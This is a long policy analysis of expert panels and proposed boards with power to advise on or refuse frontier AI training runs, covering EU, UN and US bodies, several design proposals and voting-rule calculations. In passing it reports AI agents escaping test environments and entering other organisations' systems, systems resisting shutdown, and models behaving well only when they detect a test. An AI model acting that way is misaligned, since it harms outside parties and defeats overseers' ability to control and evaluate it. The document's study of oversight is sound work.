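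The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. The publication rule does not mention alerts by name. After 1957, the American reactor committee had a stronger guarantee of publication. It also advised on licences that companies needed before building a reactor, whereas the EU panel usually has to persuade an official to intervene in something a company is already doing.

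### The panel's first months

The panel's first serious case came just after it began work, when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' live systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A configuration error had left the supposedly closed test environments connected to the internet.

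The AI Office issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and outside evaluation. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about their training data. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called the panel to a special meeting on loss of control and on AI that improves itself.

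After that meeting the panel contributed questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked about every time a model had broken out of containment, whether the escapes had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Hardwareluxx reported that earlier voluntary answers had not satisfied the Commission. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

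There is no public record of the panel issuing a qualified alert. The Commission's account of the meeting on 23 November describes the panel's work since October without mentioning one, although an unpublished alert is possible. The members had little reason to send one about these incidents, because the AI Office was already using the powers they would have asked it to use. Their questions probably did more good than a vote would have. Nobody yet knows what would happen if the panel saw a danger that the Commission preferred to ignore.

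The panel also works slowly compared with the companies it monitors. Members first met in person on 23 November, almost six months after their appointment, and were still discussing the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Staff can do little to compensate for this slowness. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and cites a report recommending at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

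### Models in training or in internal use

An alert would matter most for a scaling decision if it could cover a model before release, but the law is unsettled on whether it can. The Act applies to developers that place a model on the EU market and generally exempts research, testing and development before that point, though not tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers therefore think the summer's incidents fall outside the Act.

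The Commission disagrees, but only narrowly. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during the testing phase. The Act does apply, however, if a model escapes from the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the case the first test of the new rules. On the official's reading, an alert about a dangerous internal model that was still contained would have a weaker legal basis, though it would come at a much better time.

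People close to the Commission suggested to Bloomberg that the incidents could also be treated as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument would not require an escape, so it could cover a developer that assessed the risks of its internal work badly but had been lucky so far. No court has considered either argument.

The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 operations, so the AI Office could hear about a large training run before it ends. The panel could then, in principle, send an alert on its second trigger. But the Commission's remedies mostly concern the market. It can restrict, withdraw or recall a product, and a model that nobody outside the company can use is not yet a product. The power to require risk reduction might cover a pause in training, but the Act does not mention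 one.

So an alert could probably lead to questions about a model in training, but it is doubtful that it could stop the training. METR found that much of Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 came from unreleased models, which an alert is least able to reach. A developer that sold nothing in Europe might avoid the Act altogether. According to the artificialintelligenceact.eu guide, the rules could still apply if another company built the developer's model into a product sold there, but this reading needs confirmation.

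### The UN panel and its first report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, and the United Nations calls it the first global scientific body on the subject. More than 2,600 people were candidates for its 40 seats. According to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO. Secretary-General António Guterres then proposed a shortlist, and the General Assembly appointed the members for three years by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Bengio, who also serves on the EU's panel, shares the chair with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

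The panel must synthesise existing research each year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It has no right to inspect a model or see a company's documents. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva for their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Rudaw, a news outlet based in Iraq, highlighted the report's findings that there was no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. The report also warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Guterres told leaders that "the cost of waiting is rising".

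Between annual reports, the panel can publish shorter briefs on particular subjects, as it did in September 2026 on an incident at OpenAI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke notes that these briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The faster schedule lets the panel publish findings while they are still useful. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a UN body that assesses climate research, takes six or seven years to complete each cycle of reports, and any finding about a particular AI model would be useless by then.

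### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

A week after the July report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that readers could not check whether the panel was independent. They did not allege that anyone had captured it. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN group that recommended creating the panel.

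Their first concern was money. The report lists its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund financed by technology wealth, but does not give the amounts or any conditions. The panel also did not publish its members' interests, although other scientific bodies have long had ways to handle them. The European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, while the climate panel has a standing committee that reviews them in confidence. The EU's AI panel already publishes its members' declarations, so the UN could adopt an existing system.

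In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. A tie to a company's funder is weaker than a job at the company, and it does not show that any member softened a finding. But Oweke points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. The EU's rules would exclude any of them whose employer provides AI models.

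Tucker and colleagues also criticised the report's evidence. The report warns about developers assessing themselves, yet many of its statements about what AI can do rest on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them. This is a fair criticism of the presentation, since the panel could have marked who produced each result, but it is less fair to criticise the choice of sources. Companies hold most of the information about frontier systems, and a panel that cannot demand any of it has to use what they publish.

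The critics also objected to the report's tone of agreement. The report states that "no member endorses every point" but rarely shows where the 40 members disagreed. The critics asked for minority positions, records of deliberation and an explanation of why extreme risks received more space than the everyday harms of existing systems. Abel Wolman's signed remarks on the Sandusky test reactor in 1957 show how useful a record of individual views can be.

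The UN has publicly answered such doubts mainly by describing how it chose the panel. Guterres emphasised that candidates were independently reviewed and that members serve in a personal capacity, and he promised "independent and impartial assessments". Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, went further at the report's launch and called the realities it described "independently verified". That is too strong for a panel whose job is to summarise other people's research. An independent panel can judge whether a developer's test result is plausible, but verifying it requires somebody to repeat the test.

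Gill's own position is part of the dispute. During the negotiations, governments did not want his office to run the panel's secretariat and preferred a wider group of UN agencies. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains that UN bodies compete for money and mandates and sometimes give advice that serves their own interests. Tucker and colleagues write that the secretariat is still in Gill's office, which has its own policy aims. They want the secretariat clearly separated from the office, and pooled funding so that no single country funds a particular report.

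### The case for involving governments

Independence from governments can reduce a panel's influence, because officials are more likely to use a report if they helped to choose its questions and had a chance to object. On this argument, a panel that keeps officials at a distance may produce excellent science that nobody acts on. Oweke writes that developing countries wanted more say over nominations and a modest link through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Richer countries strongly opposed any such link.

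Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, had suggested that a committee of 15 to 20 experts, with no direct ties to industry or government, write the annual report and that a council of 40 states approve it, if necessary by a two-thirds majority. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would also require a two-thirds majority. Smaller working groups could each include up to three people with industry ties, because such people know things that outsiders do not.

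The proposal's two-thirds rule deals well with one weakness of the climate panel, where governments must all agree on each line of the summary. A single government could not block a finding, but 27 states together could still rewrite one. Several council members would be home to the leading developers. The proposal includes these states because leaving them out would damage the panel's credibility.

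The General Assembly instead chose a panel of 40 experts and left its procedures vague because governments could not agree on more detail. Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether states can filter the panel's reports or how much control it has over its agenda. A written rule would be better, even one that gave governments a limited role, since readers could then see where governments had influence. Without approval by states, the panel can at least publish a brief within months of an incident.

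### The American bodies

US law provides for expert advice on a subject close to AI scaling. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required the Commerce Department to set up the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. The Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023) notes that the committee's legal duties include advising on "progress toward artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can match or outperform people at an extremely wide range of tasks. On that basis, the centre, an advocacy group, asked the committee to support licences for new frontier models and a regulator that could pause dangerous projects. The committee could recommend such a system but not operate it. An executive order cannot abolish the committee, because Congress required it by law.

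In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security set up an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Its members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. The board had no protection against being dissolved, and the department ended it in January 2025, when the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees.

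The US president's science council, a successor to the committee that Nixon abolished in 1973, now consists largely of technology executives and investors. President Trump named 13 members in March 2026, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Larry Ellison of Oracle. They know more about computing power and its cost than most academics. They also lead companies that make money from AI development, so they are unlikely to advise slowing it down.

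None of the American bodies has the EU panel's powers, and a US standards body for frontier AI is still a proposal. The table lists the formal powers of each current body.

| Body | What it can learn | What it can make anyone do |
|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Company documents, if the AI Office and the Commission agree to request them | Make the AI Office decide on an alert within two weeks |
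| UN scientific panel | Published research and whatever companies or governments volunteer | Nothing |
| National AI Advisory Committee | What agencies and the public provide | Nothing |
| President's science council | What the White House and agencies share, besides what members know from their own companies | Nothing |

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide, then reversed the order after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues criticise both steps as executive discretion outside any statutory process. The department stopped the two frontier models faster than the EU's procedure could have, but no law provided for an expert panel to advise on either decision.

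## Proposals for a board that could approve or refuse large training runs

No existing AI board or panel has a clear legal power to refuse a training run. Several proposals would create a board with that power, through an act of Congress, a contract between companies or an industry body. Unlike an advisory board, it would not have to persuade anyone. But it would sometimes be wrong, and a wrong refusal does far more harm than bad advice that a decision-maker can ignore.

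### A board inside a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most detailed design. Her 2025 plan is meant to make the development of artificial general intelligence less dangerous if the US government takes it over, though she takes no position on whether it should. Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts legal authority to permit or forbid the project's most important steps. Board members would have the same access as on-site contractors to data centres, information and staff, and could require technical teams to report to them.

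The board's main powers would be to approve or refuse the training of a large model at each new compute threshold, and to approve or refuse particular research uses of a model inside the project. Each model would have to pass four kinds of checkpoint:

1. Before initial training, once the plans for the run are final.
2. After initial training and before post-training.
3. Before internal deployment, where the board could allow some uses and refuse others.
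4. Before the model gets wider permissions, such as access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for the next step. The board could approve that step only by a supermajority. A simple majority would be enough for lower-risk decisions that are easy to reverse, such as approving a new test.

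The board could operate under a rule that puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead with a training run. Under such a rule, the reactor safety committee's doubts about the Fermi reactor in 1956 would have been enough to prevent construction. The standard of proof could be numerical. US nuclear regulators expect a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. The AI board would set comparable limits, perhaps stricter ones for an irreversible loss of control.

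Nobody can yet meet such a standard for AI. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that researchers do not know how to write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and have no established way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, so she concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A strict board might therefore refuse every large run for years, while a board under pressure might start to accept weaker arguments as safety cases.

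In an emergency, any member of the technical staff could halt a run without a board vote. They would do so through a designated contact, who would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order an immediate halt. An employee who disagreed with a safety decision could take the dispute to an expert panel, anonymously if necessary, with a representative arguing the case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already has a similar procedure.

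### The two nuclear models

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a board made up of experts, so she rejects the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the president on atomic energy, as a precedent. Four physicists advised that committee, but they were not full members and nobody had to follow their recommendations.

Her first model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The 1988 law that created the board requires members to be "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety", and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. The department must let the board into its facilities. It may reject the board's recommendations but must respond to them, an obligation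 the government did not have to the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

The other model is the NRC. The president and Senate choose its five commissioners in much the same way. The commission makes binding rules for nuclear plants and has the final say in licensing disputes, but the law that set it up does not require commissioners to have any particular level of expertise. The board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would have the NRC's power to refuse, and its members would need the kind of expertise that the law requires of the other board, which can only make recommendations.

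The NRC had nearly 3,000 employees when she wrote, and its commissioners delegate most of their work. She thinks an AI board could decide more cases itself, because a single project would have only a few frontier models at a time. The board would still need staff to check the evidence. Her plan includes an internal audit team and a separate team that estimates risks at each checkpoint, but both belong to the project the board oversees. A board with its own technical staff would be harder to mislead. Binding power also does not guarantee independence from the president, since the 2025 order set deadlines for the NRC's own decisions.

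### Who counts as an expert

AI risk is not an established profession like nuclear safety, so appointing experts in it is harder. Hastings-Woodhouse cites surveys in which published machine-learning researchers gave lower estimates of risk than people who work directly on AI safety, while researchers at the leading companies expected advanced AI much sooner than academics did. In a survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and familiarity with those ideas strongly predicted how dangerous they thought AI was.

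She therefore warns against treating machine learning publications as a qualification. She would assess candidates on their understanding of loss of control and serious misuse, and would recruit from independent organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and people who test defence technology.

This is a sensible test of knowledge, but it also selects for opinion. If the people who know these arguments are more worried, a board of such people will be more cautious than the field as a whole. Studying the risks may have given them good reason to worry, or people who were already worried may be more likely to study the risks. A survey cannot show which explanation is right, and opponents would say that the choice of members had decided the board's verdicts in advance. Experience of testing complex systems is a better criterion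 in this respect because it does not depend on a person's view of AI. An outside body could also propose the candidates, as the National Academy does for the nuclear weapons board.

### A supervisor under contract

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a system for private companies rather than a government project. Each frontier developer would have an independent internal team with the same access as an employee. The team could halt three kinds of action, named publicly in advance: training runs that pass a set compute threshold, releases of models more capable than a set level, and the use of AI agents outside a sandbox. All participating developers would pay into a common fund, so that no company paid its own supervisor directly. A concern would go first to a named senior person in the company, then to its directors and finally to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each stage.

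None of this would need a new law at first, because the companies could agree to it by contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervision in the United States began in a similar way. Before the country had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and could suspend or expel them. But Rosenbacke and colleagues think lasting supervision will need legislation, because a developer facing a stop that put years of work at risk could withdraw from a contract or move the work abroad. For now they ask companies only to publish who can stop which work.

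The weakest part is the outside body. It would have five to seven members serving three-year terms, and no contributor could provide more than 20 per cent of its funding. Only a vote of the other members could remove a member. Under the authors' draft terms, the body is not a regulator and does not evaluate models or certify safety. Yet it would settle the most serious disputes, and only it could extend an emergency stop, which it could hardly do well without technical staff. Three of the authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

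### Bodies that would act before release

The proposals from company leaders concentrate on public release. On 14 July 2026 Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent technical experts. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers "if deemed necessary", but Hassabis does not explain who would decide this or how.

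OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test the most capable models before release. Testing would be compulsory, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. Anthropic's plan is stricter. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from its first day.

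| | Hastings-Woodhouse | Rosenbacke and colleagues | Hassabis | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Contract, later a law | Industry body under federal oversight | Act of Congress |
| Main funding | Government | Pool of developers and investors | Industry | Government |
| Training | Can refuse | Can stop above a compute threshold | Possible coordinated slowdown | Periodic assessments |
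| Internal deployment | Can refuse | Can stop agents leaving a sandbox | No stated power | Periodic assessments |
| Release | Not a listed checkpoint | Can stop above a capability level | Could become conditional on passing tests | Can recommend only |

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted his proposed watchdog to be working before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The Trump administration circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the work stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Instead, companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers: controls during training and deployment, internal teams to check them, outside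 auditors, and an independent committee of each company's directors. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Several bipartisan bills that included ways to suspend dangerous AI systems were still before Congress in late November (Tam, in *United States*).

### Lessons from Meta's Oversight Board

A company can also bind itself to a board without new legislation. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) describe the choices it would face about the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. They argue that a company can make an outside board's decisions legally binding by contract, but the worst legal consequence of disobeying would be liability for breach. They also warn that the company's other teams may assess risks less carefully if they expect the board to catch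 mistakes.

The main working example for these proposals is the Oversight Board, which rules on what Facebook and Instagram may remove. Meta pays for the board through a trust that it funds several years in advance. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two board members, reports more than 200 binding decisions on posts and more than 300 non-binding recommendations on wider policy. By the board's own count, Meta adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations wholly or partly. Meta must respond to the recommendations publicly, and had responded to 326 by December 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

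Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up boards that have irrevocable funding and publish the reasons for their decisions. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms, and the company could remove them only for cause. Yoshino and Lemos also cite their colleague Suzanne Nossel, who points out that Anthropic's constitution, its published principles for its Claude models, has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise users' rights. More generally, a statement of values needs a body that can enforce it even when the company objects.

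However, the comparison with Meta's Oversight Board supports only modest expectations. Meta gave up control over individual posts, each of which matters little to its business and is easy to restore, but kept the final say on policy. Refusing a training run is much more like overruling a company's policy. The board also remained dependent on Meta despite multi-year funding. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* reports that investment was dwindling and that Meta had so far declined to let the board work for other companies. The board later announced that Meta had provided more money.

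### How many objections should stop a run

Schuett and colleagues note that apparently formal details, such as the majority a board needs, can change what the board can do. Suppose, for example, that a board has five members who judge independently, and that each objects to an unsafe training run with probability 0.7 and to a safe one with probability 0.2. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured how well experts tell safe runs from unsafe ones.

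If *q* is the chance that one member objects, the chance that exactly *k* of the five object is C(5,*k*) × *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(5 − *k*), where C(5,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from five. The chance that the board stops the run is the sum of these probabilities over every *k* large enough to block it. The last two columns of the table assume that members often share the same errors.

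| Rule | Unsafe runs stopped, independent members | Safe runs stopped, independent members | Unsafe runs stopped, shared errors | Safe runs stopped, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three objections stop a run | 84% | 6% | 77% | 13% |
| Two objections stop a run | 97% | 26% | 83% | 23% |
| One objection stops a run | Over 99% | 67% | 85% | 44% |

A single expert would stop 70 per cent of unsafe runs and 20 per cent of safe ones. An independent board that decides by simple majority would stop more of the unsafe runs and fewer of the safe ones. Hastings-Woodhouse's supermajority would correspond to the second row if four of the five members had to approve a run. That rule would miss 3 per cent of unsafe runs, compared with 16 per cent under a simple majority, but it would stop more than four times as many safe ones.

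Whether fewer objections should be enough to stop a run depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. If one run in ten is unsafe, requiring two objections instead of three is worthwhile only if missing an unsafe run is at least 14 times as bad as needlessly stopping a safe one. Letting a single objector stop a run is worthwhile only if it is about 130 times as bad. A global catastrophe would easily be bad enough to justify either rule, but a minor accident would not. Under the two-objection rule, about seven in ten of the runs that the board stopped would be safe, so the board could look obstructive even if it was doing its job well.

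Voting at several checkpoints makes the board more cautious. If the votes at four checkpoints were independent, the two-objection rule would stop about 70 per cent of safe models at least once. The real figure would be lower, because members would carry their opinions from one vote to the next. A team whose model is stopped can return with better evidence and may still win approval. But a team that simply resubmits an unsafe run also gets another chance to win a vote.

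Shared errors worsen the results more. The last two columns show what happens if something leads all five members to the same conclusion in half of all cases and they judge independently in the other half. Each member is as accurate as before, but the two-objection rule now misses 17 per cent of unsafe runs instead of 3 per cent. If the members always voted together, five experts would be no better than one under any voting rule.

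Members of an AI board would be especially prone to making the same mistakes. They might all rely on one set of test results from the developer, and a model that detected the test and behaved well because of it would mislead every member. Safety researchers are also a small group who share training, colleagues and assumptions. A board could reduce the problem by using separate evaluators, appointing people from different fields and recording each member's view before discussion. Adding another member with the same background would help much less.

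### Advice that nobody can check

Another difficulty with a purely advisory board is that the decision-maker may suspect it of exaggerating. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission*, in which an adviser knows a fact that the decision-maker does not. In the simplest version, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The number could stand for the delay a training run needs, from none to the longest possible.

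The decision-maker wants to order exactly that delay. The adviser is more cautious and wants a delay longer by a fixed amount *b*, the bias. Both know *b*, and each suffers a loss equal to the square of the difference between the actual delay and the one they want. The adviser faces no penalty for anything they say, and nobody can verify it.

Under these conditions, the decision-maker cannot rely on exact advice. If the decision-maker believed whatever figure the adviser gave, the adviser would add *b* to the true figure. The decision-maker would expect this and subtract *b*, so the adviser would add more. Vague advice can still be believable, because exaggerating would move the decision further than the adviser wants. If the only believable messages are "short" and "long", an adviser who wants a slightly longer delay may still prefer to say "short".

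For this to work, an adviser at the border between two messages must be indifferent between the delays they would produce, so each message must cover a range 4*b* wider than the one below it. *N* messages therefore fit on the scale only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. With a bias of 0.05, at most three messages fit, covering roughly 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. With a bias of 0.25 or more, only one message fits, and the decision-maker learns nothing.

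A cautious adviser's warnings are vaguest when the danger is greatest, because the strongest warning covers the widest range of danger levels. The pattern is reversed for an adviser who prefers speed, whose warnings of great danger can be fairly precise. This may partly explain why David Parnas, a long-standing military consultant, was hard to dismiss in 1985, while Lewis Strauss could discount technical doubts about the hydrogen bomb from people who had already opposed it on moral grounds.

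The model also gives an argument for binding power. With a bias of 0.05 and three messages, the decision-maker's average loss is about 0.016. If the decision-maker lets the adviser choose, the delay is always too long by 0.05, but the loss is only 0.0025. Letting the adviser choose is better than taking advice until the bias reaches about 0.29, above which it is better to ignore the adviser. But the model assumes that the adviser knows the truth exactly, which AI experts do not, and their disagreements suggest that nobody could agree on the size of their bias either.

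Even a strongly biased adviser ends up revealing the facts when the decision-maker can check the evidence. Suppose an adviser can withhold a test result but not forge it, and the decision-maker knows the test took place. Advisers whose results most favour their case will show them. The decision-maker will then assume that anyone who stays silent has a less favourable result, so those with the next best results will show theirs too. This continues until only the adviser with the worst result has nothing to gain by speaking.

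Knowing which tests were done matters as much for a board that can refuse a training run as for one that only advises, because the developer's team then advises and the board decides. The team presents the safety case and usually wants to go ahead. Board members can treat a missing result as a bad sign only if they know every test the team ran. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from medical trials, in which researchers write down beforehand what they will test and what would count as a pass.

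Much of the evidence about AI can only be partly checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception by the company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, so a board set up today would have to take some of the developer's claims on trust. Secrecy also makes it harder to infer that a missing result is embarrassing, because the developer may have withheld it as a genuine trade secret.

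### Unelected experts

OpenAI's plan raises a democratic objection to letting an expert board approve or refuse training runs. It says that decisions about the pace of AI should not belong to "any one lab, company, or special interest group", and that representative government should make them with the help of good information. On this view, an expert centre should measure what models can do and recommend safeguards, while elected officials decide what the law should forbid.

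The principle is right, but it does not rule out a board with stop authority. Elected legislators often give agencies the power to refuse approval for things such as drugs and reactors, and they can take that power away. OpenAI's alternative also leaves each release decision to the developer until Congress passes a further rule, even though the plan says no company should have that decision.

The objection applies more strongly to one part of Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the board's power to set the acceptable level of risk. She wants the board to judge only technical safety and to leave strategy and diplomacy to others. But technical knowledge can help the board estimate whether a run has a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, not decide whether the country should accept that chance. She herself draws on a 1983 National Research Council report that separates measuring risks from deciding what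 to do about them, and she admits that competition with other countries could affect how much risk the board tolerates.

Congress could remove much of this problem by writing the acceptable level of risk into law and asking the board only whether a safety case meets it. It could also let the president overrule a refusal in writing, which would weaken the board but let voters know whom to hold responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every override recorded with a name and a reason. Schuett and colleagues suggest a company's directors might overrule an ethics board by the same majority the board needed.

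### Speed and secrecy

During a review, expensive hardware sits idle while competitors carry on. OpenAI proposes a legal deadline, after which a developer could release its model without penalty even if the evaluation was unfinished. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the plan, points out that the evaluation requirement would then be binding only to the extent that the centre had enough staff and equipment to finish on time. A developer would also benefit from any shortage of reviewers.

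The opposite default, in which an unfinished review means no permission, gives the developer a reason to hand over evidence early and to support a well-staffed board. But it also lets a slow or underfunded board block training runs without deciding to refuse them. If four of five members must approve, an absence also has the same effect as a vote against. A fixed deadline with one extension, for which the board must give reasons, would limit both problems.

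Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A widening gap between the two times would show that developers were starting new models before anyone had resolved the questions about the last ones. It would not prove that a system was dangerous, since the length of a review does not determine its quality.

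Secrecy is a harder problem. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Its findings could also be national security secrets, and officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits. The three propose setting those limits before the first secret finding. Ratings would be public, the developer would receive results in confidence, and details of dangerous capabilities would be classified.

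This would protect secrets but leave outsiders unable to judge the board's reasoning, much as secrecy kept the 1949 case against the hydrogen bomb from the public. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a useful minimum standard, under which governments and armed forces may classify the content of a decision record but never its existence. Under this rule, the public would at least know that a training run had gone to a vote and whether anyone had overruled the result.

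### Who pays and who appoints

AI companies would have a reason to try to capture a board that could refuse their training runs. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare an industry-funded AI body to the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, requires board members from outside the industry to outnumber those from inside it, but critics fear that the outsiders' interests can change over time.

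A common fund is better than direct payment, because no single company can punish an unwelcome decision by withholding its fee. But a common fund does not help if every contributor wants to go faster. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore use only non-industry money to define what counts as safe, and spend industry money on shared testing equipment. They would also tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, including to unreleased models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its funding or its access.

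Developers could capture a board through expertise and hiring as well as money. Khan notes that an agency that keeps revising its own standards is continually open to influence from whoever knows the technology best, usually the developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people moving between companies and audit work in either direction. That would slow these moves but also shrink an already small pool of experts.

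Public funding and presidential appointment would protect Hastings-Woodhouse's board from companies, but not from the government, which is the developer in her scenario. The same president who wants the most capable AI before any rival would choose the people who can refuse training runs. Senate confirmation and a limit on members from one party would help somewhat, though both parties may want the country to get there first. Staggered fixed terms and a rule that the president may dismiss members only for misconduct would probably help more.

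### Rivals who do not stop

A developer that stops while others continue may lose its lead without making the world any safer. Each proposal deals with part of this problem. A single government project would remove competition between American companies. Hassabis's rules would apply to any frontier model sold in the United States, wherever it came from. The stops on training and release proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues would take effect only after a set number of developers had signed, just as some treaties take effect only after enough countries have ratified them.

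None of these proposals would bind a foreign government. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a separate project, perhaps at a national laboratory, to develop ways of checking compliance with an international agreement. It would study whether energy use could reveal a secret training run, whether satellites could find undeclared data centres, and whether chips could enforce limits themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, accepted inspections at their missile sites under a 1987 treaty. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards and record serious incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). Such a body would not limit training, but governments might find it easier to accept.

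The risk of falling behind rivals is in some cases a serious reason not to stop, but it does not make an unsafe run safe. A system that escapes control could harm its own country first, even if others are building one too. A board confined to technical safety should therefore give the same answer whether or not a rival is close behind. If a president decides that losing the race would be worse, that political judgement should be made through a signed override.
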